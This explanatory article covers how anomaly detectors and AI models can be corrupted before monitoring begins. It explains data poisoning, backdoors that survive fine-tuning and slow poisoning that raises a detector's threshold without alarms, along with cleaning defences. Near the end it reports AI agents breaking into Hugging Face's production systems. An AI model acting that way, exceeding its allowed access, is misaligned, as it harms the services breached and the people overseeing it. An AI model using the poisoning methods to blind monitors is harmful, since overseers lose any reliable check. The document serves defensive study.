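# Verifying Training Data and Behavioural Baselines That May Already Be Corrupted

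## What a baseline is and how it can be wrong from the start

An anomaly detector monitors activity and flags whatever departs from normal by more than a set threshold. Banks use them on card payments, network administrators on traffic, and factory operators on sensor readings. The detector's definition of normal is called its baseline, which is a record of how things behaved during some earlier period, or a model fitted to that record. The detector can catch an attack that nobody has seen before because it needs an accurate description of normal behaviour rather than a description of the attack. If an intruder was already active while the operator was collecting the record, the intruder's activity becomes part of the baseline, and the detector does not flag it afterwards.

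The same difficulty arises when checking AI systems. An auditor who suspects that a model has hidden behaviour may compare it with another model, and a researcher who suspects a dataset may compare it with data from elsewhere. Both rely on a reference point, meaning something the checker accepts as good while checking something else. A comparison shows only the differences between two things, so it cannot reveal a fault that both share.

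### How an anomaly detector works

The operator begins by collecting records from a period that seems normal. What counts as a record depends on the setting. In *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), McCarthy, Powell and colleagues (2018) demonstrated commercial detectors on a robotic manufacturing system and on a process control system like those used in the chemical industry. They staged events including an unauthorised device joining the network, an unapproved firmware update and a rise in temperature.

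The next step is to build a model of those records. In *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025), the model assigns each record *x* a score *s(x)*, which is higher for more unusual records. Some detectors base this score on the distance from *x* to the nearest records in the training set. Others compare how densely records are packed around *x* with how densely they are packed around its neighbours. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses and then reconstructs each record, and the size of the reconstruction error is the score.

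The operator then needs a threshold, the score at which the alarm goes off, and sets it on calibration data: further records that played no part in fitting the model. The separation matters because a model tends to fit its own training records better than fresh ones, so a threshold taken from the training scores would usually be too low and would cause needless alarms. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe a standard way to do this with a guarantee. For a new record, count how many of the *n* calibration records score at least as high, and compute

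p = (1 + that count) / (1 + n).

The detector flags the record if *p* is at or below a chosen level α. With 999 calibration records and α at 1%, it flags a new record only if nine or fewer calibration records score at least as high. If the calibration records are all normal and come from the same distribution as new normal records, the chance of flagging a normal record is at most α.

A false positive, or false alarm, is a normal record that the detector flags. A false negative is a real attack that it passes, and the false negative rate is the share of real attacks it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Operators can count false alarms because someone reviews each one, but they have no such record of missed attacks. This is a large part of why a bad baseline can stay in use for a long time.

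### Contamination, poisoning and backdoors

Contamination is the presence of bad records in data that the operator treats as normal. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) formally describes it as an unknown fraction ε of true anomalies in a training set that the designer assumes to be normal. Designers often assume that ε is zero. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues write in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) that in practice training sets frequently contain malicious or anomalous records.

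Bad records can come from an error, an accident or an attack. An error is a false record, such as a value that never occurred but was produced by a faulty sensor or a preprocessing bug. An accident is a true record in the wrong place, as when an operator gets the times of an intrusion slightly wrong and exports part of it with the normal data. In an attack, somebody adds or alters records to move the baseline. The cause does not change how a given set of records affects the fit, since a hundred readings of the same size shift an average equally whoever put them there. But an attacker can select the records that do the most damage or attract the least notice, whereas errors and accidents are not selected for their effect. Some mathematical results depend on this difference, and Bashari and colleagues restrict their main finding about contaminated calibration data to outliers that no adversary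 has chosen.

Deliberate contamination is called data poisoning. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. Security tools are an obvious target, though not the only one. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, describes an attacker planting examples so that a monitoring model learns to treat the attacker's behaviour as normal. The operator may then install the corrupted model as a routine update.

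A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. NIST traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. The attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. NIST notes that a trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or the odd behaviour would make users suspicious. A contaminated baseline passes anything that resembles the contaminating records, and someone may run into that gap by chance, whereas a backdoor can stay dormant through any number of tests that don't include the trigger.

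### A worked example

Suppose a sensor's readings average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the operator sets the alarm threshold three standard deviations above the mean, at 130. An attack that drives the reading to 160 sets off the alarm at once.

Now suppose the attack was already under way during collection, so that 100 of the 1,000 training readings are attack readings of 160. The mean becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 160 = 106. The standard deviation rises to about 20.3 because the attack readings lie far from the rest. The threshold, three standard deviations above the mean, is now about 167, so the attack reading of 160 passes as normal.

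| Attack readings in 1,000 | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Is a reading of 160 flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 130 | yes |
| 10 | 100.6 | 11.6 | 135 | yes |
| 50 | 103 | 16.3 | 152 | yes |
| 100 | 106 | 20.3 | 167 | no |

Let *p* be the share of attack readings, *d* their distance above the normal mean and σ the normal standard deviation. The attack readings raise the mean by *pd* and change the variance to (1 − p)(σ² + pd²). The tipping point is where the new threshold equals the attack reading, which happens when 10p = 1 − 9σ²/d². With σ at 10 and *d* at 60, *p* is 7.5%, or 75 readings in 1,000. The right-hand side of the equation is always less than 1, so once a tenth of the training data consists of identical attack readings, this rule cannot flag that reading, however large it is.

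The exact tipping point is specific to this rule. A rule based on the median would tolerate more contamination, and some detectors tolerate less. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) found several that failed badly at 1% contamination on a benchmark from a water-treatment plant. The damage can also be limited to particular kinds of anomaly. *IMPACT* (2026) contaminated time-series data at rates from 2% to 10%, and the competing detectors came to accept test anomalies that resembled the contaminating ones. An intruder who was present during collection therefore gets the most useful kind of gap, because the detector accepts activity like the intruder's own.

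### Why the detector passes its own tests

An operator would normally test a detector before relying on it, usually by dividing one archive into training, calibration and test data. This makes the test circular. If a tenth of the archive consists of attack readings labelled "normal", about a tenth of the readings in each part will be mislabelled attacks too.

In the example, the corrupted detector has a threshold of 167. It raises almost no alarms on 1,000 test readings from the same archive, all labelled "normal", so the operator records a false alarm rate of about zero. A detector with the correct threshold of 130 would flag the 100 attack readings among them, and the operator would count these as false alarms, a rate of about 10%. An operator choosing between the detectors on these results would choose the corrupted one, which misses the attack.

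*Casting out Demons*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, describes a similar case with real network traffic. They trained a sensor called Anagram on uncleaned traffic from three hosts. Its false alarm rates were only 0.01% to 0.07%, but it caught none of the attack packets on any host, because the training traffic contained the same attacks. Making the sensor more sensitive, they note, would only have added false alarms. They knew what it had missed only because they had identified a specific class of attacks in the data by other means. They considered it infeasible to establish the truth about every record in a realistic dataset, and called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" because cleaning the data requires a good detector, which itself requires clean data.

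Contaminated calibration data makes a detector miss attacks even when the model separates attacks from normal records quite well. Attack records in the calibration set have high scores, so they raise the count in the formula above and make each new attack look less unusual. If 5% of the calibration records are attacks and they all score above every normal record, a detector that flags only records scoring in the top 1% of the calibration set will catch about a fifth of similar attacks. Bashari and colleagues measured this loss on six image datasets with a target false alarm rate of 1%. Replacing the contaminated calibration set with a clean one raised the number of outliers caught by 17% when the contamination was 1%, by 55% at 3% and by 96% at 5%. The false alarm rates with the contaminated sets were 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4%, all below the target. Because the false alarm rate is the easiest measure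 to watch, an operator could conclude that the detector was improving when it was in fact missing more outliers.

Published tests of robustness often leave out this effect. Ozbek and colleagues contaminated only the training data and kept their calibration and test data clean, which isolates the harm done in training. They acknowledge that this setup may be optimistic, because a fault in an archive can spread to every part of it.

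A clean test set would break the circle for attacks like the one in the example, but not for all attacks. According to NIST, *availability* poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance, usually shows up in standard performance measures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on only a few chosen cases. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a targeted attack that made malware detectors classify chosen malicious files as harmless and chosen harmless files as malicious. On a clean test set, the poisoned detectors' average F1 scores stayed close to those of clean detectors. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of malicious files caught, on a scale from 0 to 1.) A test set reveals this kind of damage only if it includes the attacker's targets, and the tester does not know what they are.

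### The same structure in models and datasets

Most organisations that use a language model did not train it from scratch. They take a base model, which another developer has trained on a very large body of text, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. They can audit the result by comparing it with the base model. This works for anything introduced during fine-tuning, but if the base model already had a backdoor, both models share it and the comparison will not reveal it. Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the backdoor. NIST describes latent backdoors, which attackers designed to survive when a later user retrains the last few layers of the model on clean data.

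Datasets have the same problem. Several defences against poisoning compare a suspect dataset with a "base set" of examples that the defender assumes is clean. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) tested such defences with a few poisoned examples in the base set. With just one, a detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns in images did worse than random guessing. For another detector, MNTD, poisoning 1% of the base set cut the AUC, a standard measure of how well a detector tells bad from good, by almost 40%.

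That standard of purity is hard to meet. If each candidate example had an independent 1% chance of being bad, a set of 100 would be entirely clean about 37% of the time, and a set of 1,000 almost never. *SAGE* (2026) likewise argues that the base sets these defences assume are likely to be contaminated at that size, and that contamination makes the defences fail.

### Unchanged and clean

Integrity is about whether data, a model or a system has changed since a given moment. It is easy to confuse this with whether the data, model or system was any good at that moment.

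Software can check integrity well. Tripwire, a tool from Purdue University, records a snapshot of the files on a computer, including a short digest computed from each file's contents. Later it computes the digests again and reports any file that someone has added, altered or deleted. It needs no definition of a good file to do this, so a malicious file that was present when Tripwire took the snapshot will keep matching its own digest, and Tripwire will report a change if someone removes the file.

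Administrators have long understood this, and their remedy was to take the baseline early. *Chapter 19. Tripwire*, a guide for people who run servers, advises creating the snapshot before the machine is ever connected to a network. Linux Journal's *Intrusion Detection for the Masses* says an integrity checker is not worth the effort unless its database dates from a clean system, and recommends building the database as soon as possible after installing the operating system from trusted media. This is sound advice for a new server, although the administrator still has to trust the installation disc. It is harder to follow for a factory that has been running for years, or for a model whose training data came from the public internet, because there may be no earlier point when anyone knew that the factory's systems or the data were clean.

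Researchers and engineers have proposed five ways to obtain a reference point when no such moment is available. The first is to find and remove bad records using the data itself, on the assumption that they are few and look different from the rest. The second is to start from a small, independently verified sample and judge everything else by it. The third is to rely on provenance, the record of where the data or model came from and every change made to it since. The fourth is to compare independent sources, which can expose corruption unless the attacker has corrupted them all in the same way. The fifth is to inspect the trained model itself for signs of hidden behaviour, whatever the state of its training data.

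## How tampering gets in before monitoring begins

Corruption can reach a baseline or a model by three main routes: the activity logs that an operator treats as normal, the datasets that developers gather for training, and the ready-made models and software that organisations download. The remedy depends on the route. If an intruder altered a log last month, an older backup may still hold the original, but a developer who downloads an image after its web address has changed hands never had a good copy. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who corrupted their own copies of data to study the effects. Confirmed attacks are rarer, and two against users of AI software, in 2022 and 2026, aimed to steal information from their computers rather than change what a model had learned.

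### Activity logs

Attack records can enter a baseline when an intruder is already active during collection, as in Cretu and colleagues' network traffic. Record-keeping faults can also let them in, even after the operator has discovered the attack. Ozbek and colleagues list missing labels, event times that do not match the sensor record, and careless merging of exported files as ways for attack readings to end up in an archive marked normal. They also describe tampering with the historian, the database where a plant stores its past readings, which can change normal values after they are recorded. Neither the faults nor the tampering requires any change to the running plant, so engineers watching the process would see nothing wrong.

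A small fault can corrupt a noticeable share of the data. A sensor that reports once a second produces 86,400 readings a day. If the log records the end of an attack 15 minutes too early, 900 attack readings stay in that day's "normal" data, a little over 1%.

Ozbek and colleagues measured the effect of contaminating detectors' training data by as little as 1%. They used 449,919 records from SWaT, a public dataset from a water-treatment testbed. Each record had 44 measurements, and about 12% of the records came from periods of attack. They trained 11 detectors on normal records alone, then again on data contaminated in one of three ways. For random injection, they added randomly chosen attack records as normal. For similarity-targeted injection, they added the attack records closest to the average normal record. For feature-noise injection, they made small random changes to some of the normal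 records. They tested contamination at 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training data and repeated everything with three random seeds, for 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones.

Random injection at 1% at least halved the F1 scores of four of the five detectors that had done best on clean data. The score fell from 0.876 to 0.398 for local outlier factor (LOF), from 0.848 to 0.335 for k-nearest neighbours (KNN), from 0.874 to 0.305 for angle-based outlier detection (ABOD), and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder, which reads sequences of records. For comparison, a detector that flagged every record would score about 0.22 when 12% of the records are attacks. The table gives each detector's results after clean training and its largest loss of F1 across all kinds and amounts of contamination.

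| Detector | What the score measures | F1, clean training | Attack records missed, clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| LOF | Crowding around a record compared with its 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Variation in the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a single record | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
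| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary drawn around the normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | What remains after removing the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) | Rarity of each measurement taken separately | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
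| Cluster-based LOF | Distance from clusters of records, and their size | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate a record from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre computed without the extremes | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The three detectors with the worst losses all judge a record by its immediate neighbours. With clean training data, an attack record lies far from everything, so its distance to the fifth-nearest training record is large and KNN flags it. Once the training data contains five records from a similar attack, that distance becomes small, and the other 99% of the data doesn't affect it. LOF compares how crowded the area around a record is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are, and treats a match as normal. It fails when the neighbours are injected attack records, because the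 areas around them are about as sparse as the area around the record itself. ABOD expects all the other records to lie in much the same direction from an outlier, which is no longer true once a few injected records lie on the far side.

PCA, HBOS and the isolation forest draw on the training data as a whole, so a small group of records has less influence. The isolation forest builds each tree from 256 records chosen at random, and at 1% contamination only two or three of those would be attack records. The LSTM autoencoder doesn't use neighbours, so its collapse needs a different explanation. The network may be large enough to learn to reconstruct the attack patterns along with the normal ones.

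Splitting the data at random probably made the neighbourhood methods look worse than they would against an unfamiliar attack. Ozbek and colleagues did this for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, so a test record could have a near copy, taken moments apart in the same attack, in the data injected into training. This is a fair model of an intruder who was present during collection and continues the same attack, but a less fair one of an intruder who arrives later with another method.

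The benchmark kept its calibration and test data clean, which made detection easier than in real pipelines, where clean data cannot be assumed. The researchers also used correctly labelled attacks to set a new threshold after each contaminated training run. LOF, KNN and ABOD still failed because their scores no longer separated attacks from normal records well, a problem that adjusting the threshold could not have fixed.

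The other kinds of contamination did less harm at low levels. Similarity-targeted injection did severe harm to LOF, KNN and ABOD as the amount rose towards 10%. Feature noise had little effect, though the researchers tried only one strength. They also did not search for the most damaging records, which a determined attacker would do. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* addresses this by estimating the smallest number of crafted records an attacker would need to get an attack past LOF, a one-class SVM or DBSCAN (a clustering method). An operator could use the estimate to help decide whether a detector is worth installing.

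An operator who chose a detector by its performance without contamination would pick one of those that 1% contamination ruined. PCA and the one-class SVM are the better choice for data of doubtful origin, since their F1 scores never fell below about 0.74. The isolation forest performed no worse with contaminated training data, but it missed 42% of attack records even when trained on clean data.

### Slow poisoning through retraining

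Normal behaviour changes over time, so operators retrain detectors periodically, often weekly. Before retraining, they usually discard whatever the current detector flagged. This removes sudden attacks from the new training data, but an attacker can avoid being filtered out by escalating gradually.

The sensor in the earlier worked example has a normal average of 100 and an alarm threshold of 130. A sudden attack at 160 sets off the alarm, and the operator discards those readings. Suppose the attacker instead keeps a tenth of each week's readings just below the current threshold. In the first week, those readings are just under 130, so they trigger no alarm and go into the training data with the rest, and retraining raises the threshold to 142. In the second week, the attacker raises them to just under 142, and the next threshold is 152. The next two retrainings raise the threshold to just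 under 160 and then to 167. After these four retrainings, the original attack at 160 passes, and the operator has seen no alarms.

The outcome depends heavily on how much of the data the attacker controls. If the attacker controls 5% of the readings instead of 10%, the same process slows down and stops at a threshold of about 142, because readings added at that level no longer push the threshold any higher. The reading of 160 would still set off the alarm. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits of this general kind for a detector that measures distance from a continually updated centre of past data. It covers attackers with full or limited control of the traffic, and the case where the operator caps false alarms.

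Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tried both sudden and slow poisoning on recorded traffic from Abilene, a research network in the United States. The data gave the volume on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 measurements a week. The detector used PCA to find the four directions along which traffic varied most, and treated variation along them as normal. It split each new measurement *y* into two parts,

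y = yₙ + yₐ,

where yₙ lies along the normal directions and yₐ is the remainder. An alarm went off when the squared length of yₐ exceeded a threshold.

This detector treats whatever varies most as normal, which an attacker can exploit. The attacker in the study planned to overwhelm a victim with a flood of traffic along one network path, known as a denial-of-service attack. During the training week, the attacker sent irregular amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, along that path. The chaff increased the variation there and tilted the normal directions towards the path. When the flood came, more of it fell into yₙ and less into yₐ.

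With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of the attacks. Chaff that added an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and chaff that added 10% raised it to 24%. The more effective of two methods added the most chaff when traffic was already heavy. In the slow version, traffic rose by 5% a week for three weeks, and the attack then had a 50% chance of going undetected. If each rise built on the one before, the total increase was about 16%, which a network administrator could easily mistake for ordinary growth.

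Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed the analysis and proposed a defence in *ANTIDOTE*. Their attacker controls one entry point to the network, through a compromised router or customers' machines, but cannot delay existing traffic or falsify the operator's measurements. They compared attackers with no knowledge of the traffic, with knowledge of current traffic at that entry point, and with complete knowledge of current and future traffic on every link. They considered the last unrealistic but included it to find the limits of the method. The detector retrained weekly on the previous week's data after removing any anomalies it had detected. The slow version of the attack, which they called "Boiling Frog", needed much less chaff than sudden poisoning to raise the miss rate by the same amount, but took longer.

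Their defence replaced variance, which a few extreme values can dominate, with a measure based on the median. They also changed the threshold formula to allow for more extreme values in ordinary traffic. Moderate amounts of chaff brought the original detector close to random guessing but had little effect on the new one. On unpoisoned data the two performed about equally well. The defence is an early example of resisting bad records without a separate clean sample. The evidence for it comes from simulated poisoning of a single network's traffic.

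PCA was among the most stable methods on the water-treatment data but among the easiest to mislead on Abilene. The two studies differ in data and settings, but the kind of contamination probably explains much of the contrast. Ozbek and colleagues added attack records by simple rules that ignored the detector, whereas the Abilene attacker designed the chaff to exploit PCA's reliance on variance. A detector that tolerates record-keeping errors may therefore offer little protection against someone who knows which method it uses.

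### Training sets

The datasets used to train large image models can contain hundreds of millions or billions of images. Storing and sharing them would be expensive and would raise privacy and copyright problems, so the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every developer downloads the images separately. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images. A maintainer may have checked an image when compiling the list, but a developer downloads whatever is at the address months or years later.

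Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve new images at the old addresses. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, and earlier experiments had succeeded with poisoning rates as low as 0.001%. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were also vulnerable. Compiling the COYO-700M list had taken nearly a year, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000 in total.

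The researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged who requested data from them. They answered every request with an error message, so they poisoned nobody's data. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To estimate the damage, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on it. They chose images whose captions already suited the attack, since someone who buys a domain can change the picture but not the caption. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time and made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The researchers trained only one type of model, so these rates may not carry over to others.

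Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. They searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since the dataset's release. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the originals, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but that search was much harder because, within about five months of release, 175 million images across 4.1 million domains had changed by their measure, mostly for ordinary reasons. They examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most altered images. The search gives reasonable grounds to doubt that a large, careless attack took place, but it could easily have missed an attack on a thousand images.

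A developer can block this route by checking each downloaded image against a cryptographic hash that the dataset's maintainer computed when listing it. Tripwire uses the same kind of digest for files. After the researchers told them of the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published such hashes. However, of the 3.3 million original CC3M images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes exactly. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, although most may just be resized or re-encoded copies.

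The second attack in the study exploits the timing of snapshots. Developers who train on Wikipedia use the copies it publishes periodically, since it forbids automated copying of the live pages. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but if an article is copied before they fix it, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. Articles were copied in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, in most cases to within about half an hour. From these predictions and 18 months of editing records, they estimated that an attacker could have placed bad edits in 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected edit limits and account blocks to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Even so, 6.5% of English Wikipedia is hundreds of thousands of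 articles, and in a later experiment about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes.

Anyone who checked a suspect passage against the live encyclopedia would find the corrected article and might wrongly conclude that the training copy was fine. The researchers suggested holding each snapshot back and applying corrections from trusted editors before release. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. The delay would help less with rarely read articles and with edits that look correct to a human reader.

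Labelling gives outsiders another way to tamper with training data. Companies often pay contractors to decide what an image shows or whether an answer is acceptable, and the contractor's decision becomes the correct answer for training. A dishonest labeller can change the label and leave the image alone, which the buyer of a lapsed domain cannot do. Spot checks work well against careless workers, who make many mistakes, but less well against someone who makes a few deliberate ones. If a company re-examines a random 1% of its labels and 50 are malicious, it has about a 40% chance of checking at least one of them, whatever the size of the dataset. The reviewer would still have to recognise that the label was malicious and not an honest mistake.

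Text written by other models can also corrupt training data. Some developers deliberately train on another model's answers, and web crawls now collect such text even when developers don't want it. Errors or slanted answers from the first model can then enter the second model's training data, usually with nothing in the text to identify their source. A crawl saved before language models came into wide use avoids most of this problem, but it contains nothing about later events. Comparing datasets from different companies is also less reliable, because both may contain output from the same faulty model.

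### Models and software from public sources

A downloaded model usually consists of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and code that loads and runs them. Altered weights can give the model a backdoor. Altered code can do anything the user's account permits, including stealing passwords or changing other files. The best-known attacks on AI software have used malicious code rather than altered weights.

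At the end of December 2022, an attacker compromised the nightly test version of PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for building neural networks. This version relied on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index of Python software. The standard installer gave the public index priority, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It sent information about the computer, along with files that included login keys, to an outside server. The stable version did not use the package. An administrator who installed the nightly version on a new Linux machine that week and took a Tripwire snapshot straight afterwards would have followed the usual advice and recorded the malicious package as part of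 a clean system.

A more recent attack imitated a model release. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models and datasets, and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attacker had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and published it under a similar name. A file that was supposed to load the model instead downloaded and ran software that steals information from Windows computers. The page appeared among the site's most popular before Hugging Face removed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reported 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer believed these figures were almost certainly inflated to make the page look trustworthy, so the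 number of victims is unclear. The page's popularity did not show that it was safe, but users could have avoided the fake by checking who had published it, or by checking a signature if OpenAI had supplied one.

Neither attack corrupted a model's weights, but both matter for baselines because an attacker with stolen keys may be able to log in as a legitimate developer and change data or models later. The operator's records would attribute those changes to an authorised user.

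In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its models' involvement. Many organisations take the models they use as reference points from Hugging Face, so a model altered there could have spread widely. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and the company was still assessing whether they had affected customers' data. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later reported finding no unauthorised change to its code or published packages and no writing to databases from the machines it examined.

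These findings do not establish whether the agents altered any hosted model or dataset. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of an unauthorised package does not show that the intruders lacked the access to make one. Hugging Face said it had verified that its own software packages were clean, but it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

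## Cleaning the data from within

Attacks are usually rare, which is the first reason to think a record can be cleaned without any outside reference. A network or factory under attack most of the time would probably fail in ways its operators could see, so in most archives normal activity greatly outnumbers everything else. An estimate that follows the majority can describe normal behaviour fairly accurately even with some bad records mixed in, and the operator can then remove whatever does not fit. An attacker who wants to change what a model learns also usually has to repeat some pattern across the poisoned records, and a search can look for that pattern.

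Methods that clean the data from within are also practical because they need no outside reference. An operator may have only the suspect data, and a supposedly clean reference may itself contain poison. These methods work only if the corrupted data is a minority.

### The median and the breakdown point

In the earlier worked example, 100 of the 1,000 readings were attack readings with a value of 160. They raised the alarm threshold from 130 to 167, so the attack did not trigger the alarm. The mean and standard deviation depend on the value of every reading, whereas the median, the middle reading when all are sorted, depends only on how many readings lie on each side of it.

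The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the readings' distances from their own median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it agree with the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

For the same 1,000 readings, the median is about 101.4 and the MAD about 7.7, or 11.4 after scaling. The new threshold is 101.4 + 3 × 11.4, or about 136, so the detector flags the readings of 160. The table compares the two rules as the number of attack readings grows.

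| Attack readings in 1,000 | Threshold from mean and standard deviation | Threshold from median and scaled MAD | Does the median rule flag 160? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 | yes |
| 50 | 152 | 133 | yes |
| 100 | 167 | 136 | yes |
| 200 | 189 | 145 | yes |
| 300 | 204 | 161 | no |

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to push an estimate as far as they liked. One sufficiently extreme reading is enough to do this to the mean or the standard deviation. The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of one half. No sensible estimate of the centre can do better, because once the bad readings outnumber the good ones, an estimate that follows the majority follows the bad readings.

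A detector can fail well before the breakdown point. In the example, the threshold rises as the share of attack readings grows, and the reading of 160 passes once they make up about 30% of the data. Even at 40%, the threshold is about 196 and would still catch a reading of 300, whereas the original rule could not catch identical attack readings of any size once they made up a tenth of the data. The drawback is some loss of precision on clean data, where the median and the MAD vary more from sample to sample than the mean and the standard deviation do.

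### Slicing the record and voting

Network packets have no single value to sort by, so the median does not apply directly. Cretu and colleagues got a similar effect by voting. They assumed that any particular attack appears in only a few short periods, as when a worm spreads quickly and administrators then patch or disconnect the infected machines. They acknowledged exceptions, such as during a flood of traffic or while a worm is still spreading.

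Their method cuts the record into time slices and trains a small model, which they call a micro-model, on each. Every micro-model then labels every packet as normal or abnormal. The operator drops the packets that too many micro-models label abnormal and trains the final detector on the rest. The score of a packet *P* is

score(P) = (1/W) × Σ wᵢLᵢ(P),

where Lᵢ(P) is 1 if micro-model *i* labels the packet abnormal and 0 if it labels it normal, wᵢ is the weight of that micro-model's vote, and W is the sum of the weights. With equal weights, the score is simply the share of micro-models that label the packet abnormal. Cretu and colleagues also tried weighting each micro-model by the number of packets in its slice, which worked slightly better.

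The method keeps a packet if its score is at most a chosen threshold V. A micro-model whose slice contained an attack will tend to label that attack normal, so the method works only if

1 − V > Nₚ,

where Nₚ is the largest share of micro-models that any one attack has corrupted. Take 100 slices with equal votes and V at 0.35. If the attack was present in 20 slices, the other 80 micro-models label it abnormal, its score is 0.80, and the method drops it. If it was present in 64 slices, the score is 0.36 and the method still drops it. At 65 slices the score is exactly 0.35 and the attack stays in.

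Because V is below one half, the method can withstand an attack that appears in more than half of the slices. However, it also discards any harmless packet that more than 35 micro-models flag as unusual, so the final detector may later raise false alarms on similar traffic. Shorter slices confine an attack to fewer micro-models, but a very short slice contains too little normal traffic to train on.

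Cretu and colleagues tested the method on 500 hours of real traffic from three hosts. They divided the first 300 hours into 3-hour slices, which gave 100 micro-models. These voted on the packets in the next 100 hours, and the packets that passed the vote became the training data for the final detector. They tested the detector on the last 100 hours, then swapped the last two 100-hour blocks and repeated the experiment. The attacks they knew about were attempts to exploit web forum software and made up between 70 and 99 packets per host.

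Without cleaning, the Anagram sensor caught none of these packets. After cleaning, it caught all of them on all three hosts, with false positive rates of 0.10%, 0.34% and 0.10%. With a list of known attack signatures but without the voting, it caught only 17% to 20%.

Even these low rates would produce far more false alarms than real ones. On the busiest host, 0.10% of about 775,000 test packets is about 775 false alarms, compared with only 99 attack packets. The researchers proposed sending every flagged packet to a closely monitored copy of the server, which would check whether the packet did any harm. This makes the false alarms tolerable, although the copy is slow and recognises only certain kinds of attack.

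Cleaning helped a second sensor, Payl, less. Payl compares how often each byte value occurs in a packet, so it misses attacks with an ordinary mix of bytes even when its training data is clean. Its detection rates rose from 0% to 77%, 40% to 61% and 64% to 87%, but its false positive rate also rose on two of the hosts, to 6.6% and 10.4%.

The researchers chose V and the slice length by checking which values caught the most known attacks. An operator who doesn't know of any attacks in the data could not repeat that step. The best settings for Anagram were similar on all three hosts, so an operator might reuse them, but three hosts are weak evidence that they would work elsewhere.

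### An attack that is always there

Cretu and colleagues also tested the case that their assumption rules out, by putting the same attack packet into every slice and into the data on which the micro-models voted. With V at 0.35, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to 29%, 38% and 36% on the three hosts. Every micro-model had learned the packet as normal, so none voted against it. The false positive rates stayed the same or fell slightly, so monitoring them would not have revealed the problem.

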